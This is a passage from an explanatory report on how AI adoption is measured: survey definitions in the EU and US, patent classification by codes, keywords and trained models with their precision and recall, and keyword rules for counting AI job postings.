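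Suppose the furniture maker stops using the chatbot but keeps using the regression. Eurostat's 2021 form included "sales or business forecasting based on machine learning" among its examples of AI use, and later versions include business forecasting in general. None of these versions specifies whether an ordinary regression is machine learning, and lawyers disagree about the same question under the AI Act. A respondent with a degree in data science may say yes because textbooks treat regression as a basic machine learning method, while an office manager who makes the same forecast in a spreadsheet may say no. The American examples leave the same question open. Adding "including linear regression" or "excluding linear regression" to the form would settle the matter for every respondent who read it, regardless of the OECD's or the European Commission's view.

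Software that contains AI as one component causes a similar problem. Luxembourg's 2025 form asked AI users how they had acquired their systems, and it counted AI built into purchased products. The 2026 Irish form has a separate question about paid cloud services that generate text, images or code, and it tells firms to ignore AI features embedded in other software when answering that question. A firm whose word processor has a built-in writing assistant might reasonably report using AI in one part of the form but not in the other.

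### Comparing countries

Comparisons within the EU are the safest, because national offices work from the same model questionnaire. In 2024, 7.90% of Cypriot firms used AI, against 13.48% across the EU, and differences in definition probably explain little of that gap. Eurostat still warns that small differences in translation or question order can reduce comparability. Answer formats also vary. Luxembourg required a yes or no for each technology in 2025, while Ireland asked firms in 2026 to tick all that applied. A tick-list is easier to skim, so some firms may overlook a technology they would have reported if they had to answer each item.

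Across the Atlantic the latest figures look almost identical: about 20% of EU firms in 2025 and 19.8% of American ones in early May 2026. The similarity means little. Besides the different questions, the surveys cover different firms at different times:

| | EU survey | US survey |
|---|---|---|
| Size of firm | At least ten workers | Any business with employees |
| Financial sector | Excluded | Included |
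| Period | Current use, usually in the first half of the year | The previous two weeks |
| Question | A list of eight technologies | One question with examples |

Some of these differences raise the European figure relative to the American one, and others lower it. Small firms use AI less, so leaving out those with fewer than ten workers raises the European figure. Leaving out finance probably lowers it, since 33.9% of American firms in finance and insurance reported using AI. The American figure is also about a year newer, which raises it relative to the European one because use is growing by several percentage points a year. But a firm that runs an AI tool only at the end of each quarter would count in Europe and might not count in the American survey, which covers only a two-week period.

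The firm sizes a survey covers can reverse a ranking, as the OECD's 2021 review shows. Japan reported that 14.1% of firms used AI in 2017, and France reported 11.4% for 2018, but Japan surveyed only firms with at least 100 employees. In France, the figure was 14.3% among firms with 100 to 249 employees and 20.7% among larger ones, so France was ahead when firms of similar size were compared. Denmark was well behind France overall, at 6.0% in 2019, but ahead among firms with at least 250 employees, at 23.5%. Korea's 2.1% for 2018 was a share of establishments, such as individual shops or plants, rather than whole firms.

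Private surveys often report much higher figures than official ones, and the sample is usually the first thing to check. A 2019 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that 58% of respondents had built AI into at least one process or product. The OECD's reviewers thought the surveyed firms were probably McKinsey's customers. Ramp's index, which put adoption at 46.6% of American businesses in December 2025, uses spending data from a company that sells payment services. The index also measures whether firms pay for AI products, not whether they use them, so Ramp acknowledges that it probably misses firms that use Google's Gemini at no extra charge through their office software.

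FEDIL's *AI and GenAI in Luxembourg Industry* (2026) is one of the few business surveys that quote the AI Act's definition in full. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, received 136 responses between January and March 2026, 61% of them from top managers. It found that 59% of organisations had either introduced generative AI across the company or had concrete uses in production. That is about three times the EU figure for AI of any kind. The legal definition is very unlikely to explain the difference, because the 59% covers only generative AI, for which FEDIL used the World Economic Forum's definition instead.

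The sample is a more likely explanation. About 22% of FEDIL's respondents came from companies with at least 250 employees in Luxembourg, but about 3% of the firms in Eurostat's survey population are that large. Technology companies made up 21% of responses, although some of these may also be large. FEDIL advises caution even in comparing its own results from one year to the next, because the 2026 respondents included more small companies and fewer manufacturers.

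FEDIL's answer categories do not closely match the AI Act either. They include "Optimisation & Analytics" as a family of AI technologies, although the Commission excludes some optimisation software and purely descriptive analytics from the definition that FEDIL quotes. A manager whose company had only a sales dashboard could read the legal text, see this category further down the form and report using AI.

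## How patents and job postings are classified as AI

Patent applicants and employers don't fill in a form about AI, so analysts decide afterwards which patents and job postings concern it. Analysts can apply one rule to all the documents, but the documents rarely contain the information that the OECD definition requires. A patent for detecting fraudulent payments may describe the checks in detail without showing whether an auditor wrote them or a learning algorithm derived them from past fraud, so a reader cannot tell whether the system infers anything. An employer who wants "a data analyst with Python" usually doesn't describe a system at all. Analysts therefore write classification rules that combine indirect signs of AI, such as a patent code, a phrase or a named skill.

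### Codes, keywords and trained models

Patent offices sort inventions by technology, using hierarchical codes. In the Cooperative Patent Classification, for example, section G covers physics and divides into much narrower classes. An analyst can choose the codes for AI techniques and count the patents that have them. The codes depend on what the office considered important about the invention, not on the inventor's choice of words, so a weeding machine that recognises plants might have only farming codes.

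A keyword search classifies patents by their text instead. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) searched titles, abstracts, descriptions and claims (the statements of what a patent protects) for terms such as "machine learning", "neural networks" and "computer vision". Anyone can repeat such a search, but an analyst who forgets a term may undercount a whole branch of AI. A patent can also be wrongly counted as AI because of a passing mention, for instance if the inventor of a memory chip lists neural networks among its possible uses.

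In 2019, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and other intellectual property, published a method that combines codes and keywords. Some codes or keywords are enough by themselves to classify a patent as AI, while others count only in combination. WIPO wanted to capture core techniques such as deep learning, functions such as vision and language, and fields of use such as health.

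The OECD published its own method a year later. In *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence*, Baruffaldi, van Beuzekom and colleagues (2020) tracked AI through scientific publications, open source software and patents. They found that AI made up more than 2.3% of inventions in 2017, counting groups of filings that involve the world's five largest patent offices. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2020), where one of the authors worked, "neural networks" and "image processing" appeared most often in these patents' abstracts.

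The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) identifies AI patents using models trained on examples. For the first edition of its AI Patent Dataset, in 2021, researchers trained a separate neural network for each of eight AI technologies, including machine learning, speech, AI hardware, and planning and control. For each technology, they collected patents that several classification systems all placed in it, then drew a random set of patents with no close links to these as non-AI examples. They trained the network to distinguish the two sets, mainly from the patents' abstracts and claims. Each network gives every patent a score between 0 and 1, and a patent counts as AI if any of its eight scores reaches 0.5.

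*The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes the current edition, which covers 15.4 million American patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023. The team switched to a newer language model and added examples that were hard for an earlier model to classify. In July 2026, the entry in the US government's data catalogue, USPTO's *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers*, still listed 2023 as the last year covered.

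### Precision and recall

Researchers judge such rules by their precision and recall. Precision is the share of documents marked as AI that are AI. Recall is the share of all AI documents that the rule finds.

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patents are about AI. A rule labels 80 patents as AI, and 60 of those labels are correct. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. An analyst using this rule would report that 8% of patents concern AI, when the true figure is 10%. In general, the reported number equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision. The total is right whenever precision and recall are equal, even if many of the patents labeled as AI are not about AI.

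Pairolero's team compared the two editions of the USPTO dataset by examining patents that the editions classified differently. Of 30 patents that only one edition marked as AI, the new edition correctly marked 15, wrongly marked 7 and missed 4. Its precision on these patents was 68% and its recall 79%, compared with 50% and 21% for the old edition. The sample is small, and because it includes only disputed patents, the percentages do not describe the dataset as a whole.

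The new edition marks about 50% more documents as AI each year than the old one. Of the 2.6 million documents up to 2020 that at least one edition marked, the two disagreed on 55%. In about 42% of the disagreements over machine learning, one model rated the patent almost certain to qualify and the other rated it almost certain not to. The USPTO used the same eight-part definition of AI for both editions, so the increase came from new training examples and a new language model. This effect is larger than most changes to a definition's wording could have.

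Users can raise the 0.5 threshold to reduce false positives. Pairolero and colleagues suggest about 0.86 for a more accurate total, or 0.93 to match the old edition's volume. Neither setting will select the same patents as the old edition.

Better models may not help much while people disagree about which patents count as AI. When USPTO examiners labelled a random sample by hand for the first edition, their precision was 35% and their recall was 82%. Later, three reviewers each checked 100 difficult patents that the new models had marked as AI. One reviewer agreed with the models 59% of the time and another only 20%. Many of these patents describe moving and manipulating data with programmable logic, and the reviewers found it hard to decide when that counts as AI.

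### Four methods on the same patents

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, applied four methods to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019: the keyword search, the WIPO method, the first edition of the USPTO dataset, and scientific citations. The citation method counts a patent as AI if it cites at least one scientific paper on AI, so it can only find AI among patents that cite research. About a third of the patents granted in 2019 did so.

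| Method | Patents marked as AI | Growth, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 377% |
| Scientific citations | 178,004 | 91% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 302% |
| USPTO model | 595,047 | 107% |

Together the methods marked about 732,000 patents, but all four marked only 10,062 of them, or 1.37%. This figure slightly exaggerates the disagreement because the keyword set is so small that the overlap could not have exceeded about 7%, even if every keyword patent had appeared in the other three sets. Fewer than one in five keyword patents appeared in all three. No two methods shared more than about 20% of their combined patents in any year.

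Estimates of AI's share of all US patents in 2019 range from 3% to 17%, depending on the method. Keywords and the WIPO method show AI invention accelerating at the end of the period, while citations and the USPTO model show that its growth had slowed. A government deciding whether AI research needs more support could find evidence for or against it.

Hötte and colleagues recommend using several methods before drawing conclusions. This is a sensible way to check whether a finding depends on the method, but averaging the four totals would not give a better estimate, because the methods capture different things. For instance, the citation method includes many drug patents, and 95% of the WIPO set falls under the physics section because WIPO's rule selects for it.

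### Counting AI jobs

Statistics on AI jobs mostly come from companies that collect online job advertisements, chiefly Lightcast, formed from a merger that included Burning Glass Technologies. Lightcast's software extracts the skills each employer asks for and converts them into standard terms, which analysts compare with a list of AI skills. O'Kane (2024) calls this a "basket-of-skills" approach and notes that the OECD and Stanford's annual AI Index use versions of it.

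Squicciarini and Nachtigall (2021), in *Demand for AI skills in jobs*, built the OECD's first list of keywords for identifying AI job postings. They studied postings from Canada, Singapore, the UK and the US between 2012 and 2018. They took most of their keywords from Baruffaldi's team and added software suggested by British government experts. The list includes general terms such as "machine learning", approaches such as "decision trees", applications such as "computer vision", and software such as TensorFlow. A posting counted as an AI job if it contained at least two keywords from different groups, of which no more than one could be software. "Neural networks" and "convolutional neural networks" counted as one keyword because they are closely related.

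Requiring one keyword instead of two would have made the number of AI jobs more than ten times as high in the early years, and about five times as high by the end in Canada, the UK and the US. Most of the extra jobs by then were advertisements that mentioned Python, a programming language with many uses outside AI. The two-keyword rule also raises measured growth. For example, if the two-keyword count rose from 1,000 to 10,000 over the period, the one-keyword count would have risen from more than 10,000 to about 50,000, growing less than fivefold instead of tenfold.

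Squicciarini and Nachtigall left linear and logistic regression off the list, although they recognised that both can serve as machine learning techniques. They preferred to miss some AI jobs rather than count many that were unrelated to AI.

Two years later, in *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries*, Borgonovi, Calvino and colleagues (2023) counted a posting as an AI job if it listed either two generic AI skills or one specific to AI, so a single specialised skill was now enough. They report in a VoxEU column that AI jobs made up 0.84% of American postings in 2022, about 0.5% in Canada and the UK, and less than 0.2% in Belgium and New Zealand. Across the 14 countries, the share rose by an average of 33% from 2019.

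In a later report on skills, the OECD says that about a third of vacancies in ten countries in 2021–22 were in occupations with high exposure to AI. This figure is much larger because exposure measures how much AI could affect the work. An accountant's job can be highly exposed even if the employer asks for no AI skills. The two figures are compatible, but a reader who saw both described as "AI jobs" would probably think one was wrong.

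### An advertisement for prompt engineering

Suppose a travel company advertises for a copywriter with experience in "prompt engineering" (writing instructions that get useful results from a generative AI model). The 2021 list predates demand for this skill, so the advertisement would not count as an AI job posting.

If an analyst adds "prompt engineering" to the list, the advertisement still fails the 2021 rule because it contains only one AI keyword. It passes the 2023 rule only if the analyst treats prompt engineering as specific to AI rather than generic. If the company had also asked for Python, the advertisement would pass the 2021 rule with the new list but not with the old one.

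The analyst also has to decide what the list should measure. Borgonovi's team wanted to count jobs that involve developing, maintaining or adopting AI, whereas a copywriter who works with a chatbot only uses a model that another company built. Including such jobs may be reasonable now that so many people work with generative AI, but it would mix demand for AI specialists with demand for people who can use a chatbot. The OECD definition doesn't help with this choice because it defines AI systems, not jobs.

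### What the 2023 revision changed

The OECD's November 2023 revision did not change a code or keyword in any of these methods. WIPO's method, Baruffaldi's and both OECD studies of job postings predate the revision, the most recent by only a month. The USPTO finished its update afterwards but kept its own 2021 definition. Hötte's team quotes the AI Act's definition as background, but none of the methods the team compares uses it.

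Squicciarini and Nachtigall cite the OECD's 2019 definition in an endnote, which begins by saying that no universally accepted definition exists, but they did not use it to choose their keywords. More recent OECD work has not tied the keywords to the definition either. A keyword annex that the OECD published in 2024 refers back to the 2021 and 2023 studies of job postings. The OECD's later skills report lists the 2024 explanatory memorandum in its references, but its figure for exposed occupations comes from vacancies advertised before the OECD revised the definition.

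### Reclassifying the archive

Analysts can apply a new classification rule to the whole archive of patents or job postings, whereas a statistical office that changes a survey question cannot put the new question to firms as they were five years ago. When the USPTO updated its models, it applied them to every document since 1976, so users can replace the old series entirely and avoid a break in the data. Using the old edition for years up to 2020 and the new one for later years would create such a break.

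Changes in vocabulary can distort the trend even when the same rule is used for every year. Google released TensorFlow at the end of 2015, so no employer could have asked for it in 2012. Some of the growth in AI skills since then reflects new tools for work that people previously did with other software. The keyword method for patents favours terms that became prominent after the mid-2000s, which may partly explain the fast recent growth it shows. Trained models have a similar problem. About 90% of the difficult examples that the USPTO team added from earlier years date from 2018, and a model trained on them may be less reliable on patents from the 1980s.

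Patent offices also revise their codes, splitting some and retiring others. The USPTO team could not reuse its original searches for training examples because the codes for AI had changed so much. Analysts need to know whether their data contain the current codes or those from the date of publication, because a search for a new code will find no old patents unless the office has reclassified them.

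Burning Glass said that it had expanded its coverage of job postings over time, so a rising number of AI jobs could partly reflect a larger collection. Squicciarini and Nachtigall therefore also report AI jobs as a share of all postings. The share corrects for growth in the collection, but not for changes in the mix of jobs it covers. If a supplier adds a large site for technology jobs, the AI share will rise even if no employer has changed its hiring.

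### Comparing countries

The USPTO dataset contains only American documents, and inventors are more likely to seek patents in their home market. Chinese applicants account for 1–2% of the AI patents in Hötte's comparison, whichever method is used. In Baruffaldi's data, which draw on several patent offices, inventors based in China contributed nearly 13% by the mid-2010s. The gap also reflects different periods, since Hötte's figure covers three decades and China's growth came late. Even so, American patents alone are not a sound basis for ranking China against the United States.

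Codes and keywords are easier to apply worldwide than the USPTO's models, which need far more computing power. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses codes and keywords for a global dataset that supplies Stanford's AI Index. For 2020, it found just over 10,000 AI patents and about 65,000 applications worldwide. The first edition of the USPTO dataset, with a threshold chosen to give an accurate total, has nearly 150,000 for the United States alone. That is about twice the global total of patents and applications, so the two datasets can't be combined to calculate the US share of AI patents.

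Language differences also complicate the use of job postings. A German employer might ask for "Machine Learning" or "maschinelles Lernen", and comparisons between countries work only if the data supplier records both as the same skill. English-language data need cleaning too. Squicciarini and Nachtigall found one program recorded as "Torch (Machine Learning)" in Canada and the US but as "Torch" in Singapore and the UK, and had to assume that employers meant the same thing.

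Lightcast's international comparisons leave out European countries where it has less data. Squicciarini and Nachtigall cite an estimate that online advertisements covered 60–70% of all American openings in 2013, and these advertisements tend to over-represent skilled jobs. If employers in a country advertise only their professional jobs online, AI will make up a larger share of its postings than of its vacancies. Comparisons by industry are even less reliable, because 23% of American postings, 47% of British ones and 65% of Singaporean ones had no sector recorded in 2018.
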